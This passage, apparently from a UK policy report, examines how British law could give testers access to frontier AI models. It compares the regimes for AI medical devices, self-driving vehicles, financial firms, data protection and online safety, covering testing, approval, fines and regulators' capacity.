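If Parliament gave AISI or another body a right of access, the law would have to specify when that right began. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 proposed that developers voluntarily share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release, although OpenAI executives said later that month that no such process existed yet (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). A British law could also allow 30 days, counted from the day testers had a working connection and the necessary documents. Otherwise, a developer could spend most of the period setting up access. If American and British testers each took 30 days in turn, the developer would wait 60 days, so the law should encourage them to work at the same time.

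The law would also have to specify which version of a model must be tested. A month after its first results, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Some of the increase could be due to chance, but a law that accepted any early version would let a developer submit a weaker model than the one it planned to sell.

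Developers could instead provide early snapshots of a model for the slow tests, then the final version for a shorter set of repeat tests. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, would show whether the files had changed since the test. The law would need a separate rule for software added around the model, because new tools or weaker filters can make a system more dangerous without changing those files.

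A promise of discretion is not enough to protect confidential information. In December 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Commons business committee an unredacted METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, saying that publishing the redacted material could help other developers move faster. Byrne replied that this was no reason to withhold it from MPs in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Both have a point, and a law could settle such disputes in advance by listing what the tester, the regulator, Parliament and the public may each see. It could also make leaking a crime, just as it is already a crime for tax officials to disclose a taxpayer's affairs.

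Fines would have to be large enough to matter to a company with billions of pounds in revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue for breaches. An access law should penalise refusing, stalling, or supplying the wrong version of the model, but not a bad test result, because a developer that expected a fine for bad results would have more reason to hide them.

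Even a strong law might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain, so a duty that applied to British sales would not have covered it. The duty could have covered Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, which used the same underlying model with more restrictions. If British law had included a right to test Fable 5.1 with its safeguards off, those tests would have revealed much of what AISI wanted to know about Mythos 5.1.

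A direct order from Washington would be harder to deal with. If American export rules prohibited Anthropic from giving AISI a model and British law prohibited selling it untested, the company could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. Parliament could pass a law letting ministers accept an American test in such cases, provided that AISI could see the full results and question the people who ran it. Britain would also need an agreement with the US government.

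## Regulators that approve products: medical devices and self-driving vehicles

British law already requires someone to judge the safety of AI medical devices and self-driving vehicles before the public can use them. The law on medical devices is older than modern AI and has had to be adapted to cover it. Parliament wrote the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifically for self-driving vehicles.

### When software counts as a medical device

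The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The MHRA infers that intention from the label, the instructions and the advertising. The regulations do not normally cover an app that records how well someone sleeps. If the company starts advertising it as a way to detect sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing), the app becomes a medical device even if its code has not changed.

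A small difference in intended use can decide whether an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes, is a medical device. The health technology news site HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology AVT AI Scribe Medical Device Qualification Guide* gives examples that do count as devices, including software that suggests diagnoses for the clinician to rely on. A company still unsure after reading the MHRA's guidance, *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, can ask the agency.

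The agency also set out how it expects makers of scribes to manage risks. The law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* that the agency has no jurisdiction over scribes that are not medical devices, so their makers may have no legal duty to meet these expectations.

### Risk classes and self-declaration

A medical device belongs to Class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device assesses it, declares that it meets the law, registers it with the MHRA and starts selling it. According to NHS guidance for innovators, an approved body must first assess any device in Class IIa or above, and any Class I device that is sterile or has a measuring function.

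According to MedDeviceGuide, software in Great Britain is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" and otherwise usually in Class I. The maker of the hospital triage tool from earlier sections could argue that its product only ranks patients and doesn't diagnose them. If that succeeded, the tool could go on sale in Manchester without outside assessment, even though a mistake could kill someone. Northern Ireland follows newer EU rules, under which the class depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

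Babylon Health registered its symptom checker, which advised users whether to seek care, as a Class I device. A hospital consultant spent years publicising cases in which the checker appeared to miss signs of serious illness, and the MHRA eventually told him that it shared his concerns.

The MHRA's 2021 consultation, *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device*, proposed classifying software by risk, following an international scheme. Five years later, manufacturers were still declaring many AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class. Experts advising the agency noted that nobody verifies a Class I manufacturer's statement of intended purpose when the device enters the market. The trade association ABHI told the MHRA that enforcement against self-declared devices had been "especially low-visibility".

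### The evidence and who checks it

Whatever a device's class, its manufacturer must have documented evidence that it meets the law's essential requirements for its intended use. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, from the UK government, confirms that these general requirements cover bias and the risk that a tool won't work on patients unlike those in its training data. The technical file for a scan-reading tool would normally contain a precise statement of its purpose, an analysis of what could go wrong, records of how the company built and tested the software, and clinical evidence that it works.

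An approved body reads the file, or a sample of files for lower-risk products, and audits how the company designs and controls its products. It can ask for more evidence or refuse a certificate, but it does not usually run the software on its own scans. The MHRA designates and audits the approved bodies but does not assess most devices itself. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the European CE mark, so the assessor may be a notified body in Germany or the Netherlands.

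The MHRA tests some products itself. Its laboratories in Hertfordshire check batches of vaccines before doctors can use them. It has no equivalent laboratory for AI. To test an AI product, an assessor would need thousands of patient records with reliable answers to compare its output against.

The MHRA has well over 1,000 staff, but they also cover medicines, vaccines and blood products. It charged about £260 to register devices in 2025, which pays for very little scrutiny. A company that wants to try an unapproved device on patients must notify the MHRA, which then has 60 days to object. Under its 2023 fees, the agency charged roughly £7,500 to £15,600 for this. The ten or so approved bodies charge commercial rates, and a full assessment can cost tens of thousands of pounds and take a year or more. At least one approved body, Scarlet, specialises in software.

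Manufacturers still have duties after a device is approved, and regulations that took effect in June 2025 require them to monitor devices in use more closely. The regulations work best when a device fails visibly, as when a pump stops. A model that slowly gets worse at reading scans from a new machine may never cause an incident that anyone traces to the model.

### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox for AI medical devices, where companies and the regulator study how the existing rules work on real products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with five participants. FMAI Hub's *AI Airlock* describes two of the products, a program that predicts the needs of patients with chronic lung disease and a Philips tool that summarises radiology reports. The schedule was tight, and the agency wrote in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the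 results were only a snapshot of the companies' validation work.

The second phase ran until March 2026. It attracted 51 applications for seven places, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Three products were tested in more than one environment, and the MHRA and outside experts examined the other four only in simulation workshops.

| Product | What it does | Main question |
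|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes of consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? |
| Numan's Nu and Aegis | Converse with and monitor people losing weight | When does wellness support become a medical device? |
| NHS England's Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How should planned updates work? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can anyone monitor a tool for rare diseases? |
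| DeepX AI | Sorts possible skin cancers by urgency | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reads slides of bowel tissue | Which measures of accuracy are right? |
| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | What if the software sees more than the pathologist? |

The TORTUS trial is the most useful for designing tests because the company compared two safeguards in a virtual environment and in real consultations. One safeguard removed invented content and worked in both settings. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the model. It did well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the model. A regulator that saw only the virtual results would have credited the product with a protection its ordinary users didn't need.

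About 39 per cent of real notes showed signs of content outside the scribe's stated purpose when the safeguards were off, and 20 per cent when they were on. The improvement presumably came from the first safeguard. But a scribe is hard to regulate by its stated purpose if a fifth of its notes still go beyond it.

TORTUS also achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. If this means that 11 in every 1,000 statements were wrong, and errors are independent, a note with 30 statements has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted an error rate below one in 100, but clinicians replied that they could not promise this for their own notes. Workshop participants preferred a standard that combined the frequency and severity of errors. This is sensible, because otherwise a misspelt street name would count the same as a wrong dose.

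They also warned that doctors check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. A company could look for this by recording how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit it. Neither measure is conclusive, because doctors may also edit less when the notes are better.

Octopath found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. An assessor who treats the pathologists' count as the right answer would penalise a tool for correctly finding cells they missed. Octopath's sensitivity was about 91 per cent but varied from week to week, which its makers attributed to changes in the patients. Chance may also have contributed, since in a week with 50 true cases it could move the figure by about 8 percentage points either way.

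The Airlock is a way for the MHRA to learn, and its results are weak evidence that any of the seven products is safe. The agency advised on methods, but the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. A programme that takes seven products at a time also cannot replace approval for the rest of the market. The health department is funding a third phase for three years from April 2026.

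### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally has to go back to its approved body before making a significant change to a device. This requirement suits a hip replacement better than software that the manufacturer wants to retrain every month. The approved body could spend much of its time reassessing small improvements, or the manufacturer could delay an update that patients need.

A predetermined change control plan deals with this by letting the manufacturer get approval for future changes at the start. The manufacturer specifies which changes it may make and when, what tests each new version has to pass, how it will monitor the result and how it will return to the old version if something goes wrong. The approved body assesses the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make any change within the plan without further approval. American law has allowed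 such plans for medical devices since 2022.

NHS England drew up a plan for changes to its discharge-summary tool, covering the language model, its instructions, the reference data and the monitoring. Each change has defined triggers and tests, and a person must sign it off. The tests use the measures that staff would monitor in daily use, such as how often summaries contain invented facts or leave something out. The plan blocks any new version that misses a threshold.

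A plan for updates should compare each new version with the one that the approved body assessed, and require new test cases each time. If a plan instead let each update to a tumour-finding tool lose up to half a percentage point of sensitivity compared with the version before, eight updates could all pass and still reduce its sensitivity from 95 to 91 per cent.

The Airlock's participants found that the technical type of a change does not show whether it matters. DeepX explored reducing, in stages, how often a clinician has to confirm the software's answers, which would remove a safeguard for patients without changing the model. Replacing the language model inside Safe Summarisation could be a minor change if the new model came from the same family, but a major one if it reasoned differently.

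British law had no formal provision for these plans during the trials. A draft of the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would add one, but only for devices that an approved body assesses. It would not cover Class I software or general diagnostic tests such as PANProfiler. A company could therefore change the language model in a self-declared scribe without anyone outside the company having approved either the original or the plan.

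### Chatbots and general-purpose models in the clinic

Device law depends on a product's intended purpose, so it does not cover a general-purpose chatbot unless the developer presents it as medical. Without that, the MHRA has no technical file to inspect, even if a doctor uses the chatbot to check a dose.

A company can also move into medicine gradually. Numan's product combined lifestyle advice with test results, a long-term memory and advice for particular conditions. Workshop participants thought that each feature might be low-risk alone but that together they made the product look like a medical device. For example, a memory feature that recalls someone's symptoms to make a chatbot friendlier may use the same code as one that monitors a disease.

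Disclaimers do little to fix this. When participants discussed the rules in the abstract, they gave weight to wording such as "not for diagnosis". When shown concrete products, they paid much more attention to what the software did. A patient who reads that her results look like iron deficiency anaemia will probably act on it despite a disclaimer. She may act even if the software tells her only that her haemoglobin is low.

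A medical company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model also faces the risk that the supplier will change the model. The MHRA reported participants' concern that such changes are hard to link to any particular event. A contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes would help, but a small company may lack the bargaining power to get one from a large American developer.

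The agency could treat more chatbots as medical devices based on how people actually use them. This would catch products whose makers use disclaimers to avoid regulation. It would also make the developer of a general assistant answerable for every medical question users asked, and some developers would respond by blocking health questions altogether. A better rule would apply once a company knew that medical use was common and had designed or advertised features that encouraged it.

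### The National Commission and device reform

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer calls for evidence tend to have strong views, so the figure does not represent doctors or patients in general. By December 2025 the commission had agreed that regulation should prepare for much more general AI systems, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*.

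In recommendations published on 10 September 2026, the commission called for better treatment of self-declared Class I software, a clearer definition of a medical device, a legal way to approve updates in advance, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. It also proposed staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A company would first supply its product to a few hospitals able to manage the risk, then use the evidence from them to apply for full authorisation.

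Staged authorisation would address the problem that TORTUS exposed, which is that some faults appear only in real use. But patients in the first hospitals would face risks that testers have not yet measured. Those hospitals would need extra safeguards, such as a second reader for every scan and a rule that ends the trial if results are bad. Without a deadline for the full application, a provisional licence could become permanent on weaker evidence.

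The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On the same day the MHRA opened applications for the Airlock's third phase, which will focus on monitoring products in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting the recommendations does not change the law, and MedDeviceGuide's *UK Medical Device Regulation Post-Brexit* (2026) describes several consultations, policy reversals and extended deadlines between 2021 and 2026. That history is a reason to judge the reform by the regulations ministers make.

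The MHRA also may not have enough money, since staged authorisation and checks on Class I software would both add to its work. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advised ministers, had earlier asked for a long-term funding commitment so that the MHRA could regulate AI properly. HTN reports that the government accepted this only "in principle".

### The Automated Vehicles Act: careful and competent driving

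In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act for Great Britain that filled the gap in road safety law that the white paper had pointed out. The Act was based on a long review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. It applies to vehicles that can drive themselves without anyone watching the road. A car that steers and brakes itself but needs an attentive driver stays under the ordinary rules.

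The Transport Secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test". It must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, at least in the places and conditions that the authorisation specifies. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptable standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

Ministers must set out what is acceptable in a statement of safety principles, consult on it and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

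This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because accident figures include people who were drunk, speeding or half asleep. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records the death rate of careful drivers as a group. If that rate were half the average, a company's vehicles would need to cover twice the already impractical distance to show from deaths alone that they met the standard.

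UN Regulation 157, an international rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways, shows how to make the standard testable. Its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver. If another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. At 60 kilometres an hour, the driver's car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the software should too. A tester can run thousands of such situations in a simulator, but the method works only for situations somebody has thought to include.

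As with medical tools, a good average could hide harm to particular groups. Software that prevented many motorway crashes but caused more collisions with cyclists might improve road safety overall. The statement of principles will have to specify whether that is acceptable.

### Authorisation, operators and investigation

A vehicle must first meet the ordinary technical standards for its type. For its self-driving feature to be authorised, a company such as the carmaker or software developer must take on the role of "authorised self-driving entity". The company must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job. It then remains responsible for how the vehicle drives, including after software updates.

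Some authorised vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over when prompted. While the car is driving itself, this person cannot normally be prosecuted for how it drives, but they must still be fit to drive and respond to a prompt to take over. Other vehicles, such as robotaxis, will have no user-in-charge and will need a licensed operator to oversee journeys and deal with breakdowns and emergencies. The vehicle and the operator need separate approval because a robotaxi that drives well can still be dangerous if nobody responds when it stops on a level crossing.

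The Transport Secretary can suspend, change or withdraw an authorisation, demand information and fine companies. Withholding safety information, or giving false information, is a crime. A regulator that relies on companies for evidence needs severe penalties for those that leave some of it out, as an American case shows. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended the company's permits, and officials complained that Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging.

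The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate why incidents happened, without assigning blame. They have powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. Their findings could help every manufacturer, whereas a prosecution would focus on one.

Companies also may not market an unauthorised vehicle to the public in a way that would make people think it can drive itself. Medical device law depends on what a manufacturer says its product is for, so a chatbot's maker can hint that it is fit for clinical use without having it assessed. A similar ban on such hints would close part of that gap.

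### How far the Act had taken effect by late 2026

Most of this system was still in preparation. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the safety principles in the summer of 2025, and on the wider rules that December. It planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no vehicle could have gone through the new authorisation by December 2026, and the regulations that would set fees and procedures had not yet been made.

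Ministers brought part of the system forward, announcing in June 2025 that companies could apply to run small taxi-like and bus-like pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, using a separate permit for passenger services. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. These permits let ministers gather experience before the main system starts, much as the medical commission's staged authorisation would.

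The department is preparing the system with two of its agencies. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which has a few hundred staff, approves new types of vehicle. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency is far larger. It runs driving tests, oversees roadworthiness and enforces the rules on lorries and buses. It has struggled to meet demand for practical driving tests, for which learners were waiting an average of about 22 weeks in September 2025. Ministers would be unwise to make it supervise self-driving software without giving it specialists and a separate budget for the work.

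### Who actually runs the tests

Neither regime depends on a state laboratory that puts every AI product through its own tests.

| | Class I medical software | Medical software in Class IIa or above | Self-driving vehicle under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before release | The manufacturer | An approved body | The Transport Secretary |
| Who produces the evidence | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, often with hospitals | Mainly the company, with official checks |
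| What the state does | Registers the device and can act later | Supervises the approved bodies and can act later | Authorises the vehicle, licenses any operator and monitors both |
| Position in December 2026 | In force; reform accepted | In force; reform accepted | Passenger pilots first; full system planned for late 2027 |

Vehicle approval comes closest to independent testing, because the certification agency's engineers can watch a manufacturer's tests on a track or carry some out. An approved body for medical devices relies more on documents. Reviewing evidence costs less than producing it, and a good assessor can spot a badly designed trial. It is harder to detect that a company has omitted a trial because it disliked the results.

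Medical assessors could do more testing at a moderate cost. PANProfiler's developers proposed a national reference dataset of tissue slides from different laboratories, including difficult cases and a representative mix of patients. If an independent body kept part of it secret, an assessor could run each new tool on the same slides and compare the results. The MHRA warned that such a dataset could become outdated, and that companies would fit their products to it if they could also use it for development. It is also unclear who would own and maintain it. Solving these practical problems once would help every company that makes this kind of tool.

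### What general AI lacks

A tool for finding bowel cancer has a defined use, so an assessor knows which patients to test it on and what counts as a mistake. Driving is a much broader skill, but the Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers limit its use in a similar way by authorising self-driving in one setting at a time, perhaps starting with motorways in daylight. A frontier model has no comparable limits on its use, and approving particular products built on it would leave the model itself unassessed.

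It is easier to ensure that a company is responsible for the product. Before 2024, it was unclear who would be responsible for a car with no driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, such a car can be authorised only if a suitable company accepts that responsibility. A law on frontier models could likewise require a named company, with enough money and staff in Britain, to accept responsibility for a model before anyone sold access to it in Britain. This would not work for an open-weight model that people download from abroad.

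The power to refuse approval is the simplest to write into a statute. An approved body can withhold a certificate and the Transport Secretary can refuse an authorisation, while AISI can only advise. But this power achieves little if nobody examines the product before it goes on sale, as with Class I software. Neither the MHRA nor any of the vehicle agencies has had to examine a product across every possible use, which testing a frontier model would require.

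## Regulators that supervise firms: finance, data protection, online services and equality

A lender does not need approval to use a new credit-scoring tool, and neither does a shop that buys the CV-sorting tool from earlier sections. However, some of their regulators' powers apply before a system is in use, and a few amount to compulsory testing.

### Tests that financial firms already have to run

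Under rules that Britain inherited from the EU, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using it on a market. The firm runs the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, checks that it works with the exchange's systems, and then introduces it with limits, such as caps on the number and value of its orders. The firm must also be able to cancel all its orders at once. Such rules exist to prevent failures like the one in 2012 at the American firm Knight Capital, which installed new software incorrectly on one of its servers. The resulting orders cost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

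Banks face a stricter rule when they use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against bad loans. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, must approve such a model before a bank uses it. PRA staff examine how well the model predicts defaults, and the bank must normally have used a similar rating system internally for three years. The purpose of this approval is to keep the bank solvent. A model could predict total losses accurately and still overstate the risk of lending to one group of borrowers.

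The PRA expects banks that have this permission to follow its 2023 Model Risk Management Principles for their other models. A bank should list all its models, rank them by the harm they could do, and have people who did not build a model check it. A senior manager takes responsibility for the whole process. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the principles deliberately included factors relevant to AI. PRA staff have also discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to deal with overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training data that will not recur.

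The PRA relies on each bank's own staff to do this checking. These staff can test the answers of a language model bought from an American developer, but they usually cannot inspect its training data.

The rules that protect customers are looser. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers and, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them. Insurers must test new products before selling them. The FCA has set no pass mark for credit-scoring tools, so each lender decides how to check whether its tool treats groups of applicants fairly.

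### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA also helps firms to test AI voluntarily. In AI Live Testing, a firm tries out a tool on real customers in a controlled market setting, according to Retail Banker International (2026). FCA staff and Advai, a London AI-testing company, advise the firm on managing risks and monitoring the tool.

The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms for the scheme. Seven joined the first, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight joined the second, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian (FCA, 2026). The second group began testing in April 2026. Its products include investment support, checks for money laundering, and AI agents that make payments. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first three months of 2027.

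Live testing can reveal faults that appear only with real customers, as the MHRA's trial of the TORTUS scribe did with real doctors. But those customers bear the risk of any fault that earlier tests missed. The FCA regulates about 42,000 firms, so 15 places cover very few of them. Firms that volunteer to have a regulator watch are probably better prepared than most. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement in response.

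The FCA has promised to avoid extra rules for AI and instead publishes guidance on the existing ones. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from live testing. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare each use of AI with these examples and be ready to show evidence.

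### Stress tests and shared suppliers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests specific to AI. In a stress test, supervisors work out whether firms or markets could withstand a particular shock. This can reveal dangers that testing a single product would miss. Suppose 20 investment funds each use an AI agent that sells £50 million of bonds when prices fall by 2 per cent. One fund's sale might hardly affect the market, but if all 20 agents react to the same fall, they sell £1 billion of bonds, which may push prices down further and set off more selling.

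Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the committee's criticism. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. She wrote that the Bank was studying AI scenarios to inform its ordinary stress tests and working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign authorities to simulate how trading agents might all do the same thing at once.

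Breeden's letter reported that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, though the risk could grow rapidly. That was a reasonable argument against a separate exercise in April, but it depends on the Bank noticing when that changes. The Bank talks to firms regularly, but it and the FCA survey the sector's use of AI only every two years. To judge whether agents are likely to act together, supervisors would need more recent information about which firms use the same underlying models.

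The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. A designated company must test whether its services could keep running through a severe disruption. Regulators can give it directions and, in extreme cases, stop it from serving financial firms. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

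Financial regulators could use this power on a foreign model developer directly, instead of through the banks that buy its products. But the power exists to protect the financial system from service failures, so it would be better suited to dealing with outages than with a model that stays online but gives slightly wrong answers for years.

### How far the financial regulators can test and intervene

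The FCA and the PRA can each demand information from a firm and make it pay for a report by an independent expert, known as a skilled person, so they don't have to rely entirely on what the firm chooses to disclose. The FCA could in principle ask such an expert to run a lender's new credit-scoring tool on past loan applications before the lender started using it.

The FCA can also restrict what a particular firm does, or ban a type of product or marketing for up to a year without consulting first. It used the second power from January 2020 to stop the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors. It could therefore delay an AI product it was worried about, if it knew about the product. Firms must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know, but this does not require them to report every new model.

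The FCA has about 5,000 staff and had a budget of roughly £780 million in 2025–26, funded by the firms it regulates. The PRA has around 1,500 staff. Both have far more staff than AISI has technical staff (100 or so), but most of them do work unrelated to AI, and the totals do not show how many could examine a model. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, recommended in July 2026 that the FCA expand its AI Lab, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

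The review also recommended adapting the FCA's perimeter, which separates activities that need its authorisation from those that do not. Research for the FCA found that a fifth of British adults, about 11 million people, were likely to use AI that could act on its own within goals they had set. The FCA can hold a bank responsible if the bank's agent moves a customer's savings into a bad investment, but if a general-purpose assistant does the same, the FCA may first have to establish that the assistant's developer needed authorisation. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but these expectations do not extend the FCA's legal powers.

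### Data protection: assessing risk before use

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act in any field where organisations use personal data, including most AI used in lending, recruitment and policing. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. Such uses include extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

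An employer planning to use the CV-sorting tool would normally have to describe what the tool does with applicants' data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to applicants and say how it will reduce them. Because the law does not specify a measurement, a sample size or a pass mark, a careless employer might copy the supplier's assurance that the tool is unbiased instead of testing it to identify the risks, as a careful employer would. The employer does not normally have to publish the assessment or send it to the ICO.

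If the assessment shows that a high risk will remain despite these measures, the organisation must consult the ICO before it starts. The ICO has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take another six weeks if the case is complex. For police forces and other law enforcement bodies, the limits are six weeks and one further month. The ICO can pause the eight-week period while it waits for information. It can also prohibit the plan.

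This comes close to prior approval on paper, but the organisation rates its own risks and has no duty to consult if it calls the remaining risk "medium". A regulator could close this loophole by specifying that certain uses, such as ranking job applicants, count as high-risk until tests show otherwise.

If a regulator sees a firm's risk assessment late, people may use a product for months before its risks are properly assessed. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat, in February 2023. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024, when people had been using the chatbot for 15 months.

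### Compulsory audits and orders to stop

The ICO can also make an organisation undergo an audit, whether or not its product is on sale. ICO staff can enter premises, inspect documents and equipment, watch how the organisation uses data and interview employees. Training a model on personal data counts as using the data, so the ICO could audit a developer in Britain months before release. However, it could check only for breaches of data protection law, not whether the model could help someone make a virus.

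The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO the power to require an organisation to pay for a report from an approved expert, much like the FCA's skilled-person reports. It also let the ICO require people to attend interviews. The expert reports could be more useful than the interviews for AI, because the ICO could specify a test without employing the people who ran it.

In November 2024 the ICO published the results of audits it had carried out, by agreement, on suppliers of recruitment software. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and the guesses were not accurate enough to check the tools for bias. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations. Auditing suppliers meant it could correct a fault for many employers at once, but the companies were already selling these tools.

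When an organisation breaks the law, the ICO can order it to stop and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check staff attendance. The organisations had already processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 people.

The ICO has about 1,000 staff, who deal with data breaches, nuisance calls and freedom of information as well as AI. Most of its money comes from the annual fees, between £52 and £3,763, that organisations pay for using personal data. White & Case's *AI Watch* lists foundation models, emotion recognition, facial recognition and biometrics among the ICO's AI priorities in 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that Ravi Naik, a solicitor, told the human rights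 committee that regulators needed the skills to examine technology as well as the power to investigate it.

### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

Before the 2025 Act, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone by purely automated means only if the person had explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary, or another law authorised it. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make such decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

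The Act replaced a restriction that applied before a decision with rights that people mostly use afterwards. A rejected borrower who complains may get only her own decision reversed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, told the committee that redress was expensive and unlikely to succeed. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the same hearing that the Act had "decimated" people's protections. That overstates the change, because these safeguards and the duty to assess high-risk uses remain.

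### Ofcom's risk assessments and power to require a test

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. Companies that run search engines or content-sharing services must assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, of content that could harm children.

A company must update its assessment before it makes a significant change to how a service is designed or works. A social network that wants to add an image generator should therefore assess it before launch. But a company starting a new service has up to three months after launch to complete its first assessment, so a new business built around an image generator could lawfully release it to the public before finishing the assessment. Parliament could remove this difference by requiring new services to complete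 their assessments before launch too.

Ofcom can require a company to carry out a test or demonstration and let Ofcom's staff watch remotely as the system runs. For example, Ofcom could require a video platform to set up 50 test accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and record how many of the first 1,000 recommendations to each account promoted self-harm. This power is more explicit than any the ICO or the FCA has. But the Online Safety Act sets no numerical pass mark, so Ofcom would have to judge whether the result showed a breach of the company's duties. Ofcom also has no general power to delay a launch until a company has run the test.

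Ofcom can fine a company that breaks its duties and order it to take particular steps. In serious cases, it can ask a court to make other businesses, such as payment companies or internet providers, withdraw their services or block access. Such an order can affect a foreign company that ignores a fine, but it usually comes late in an investigation.

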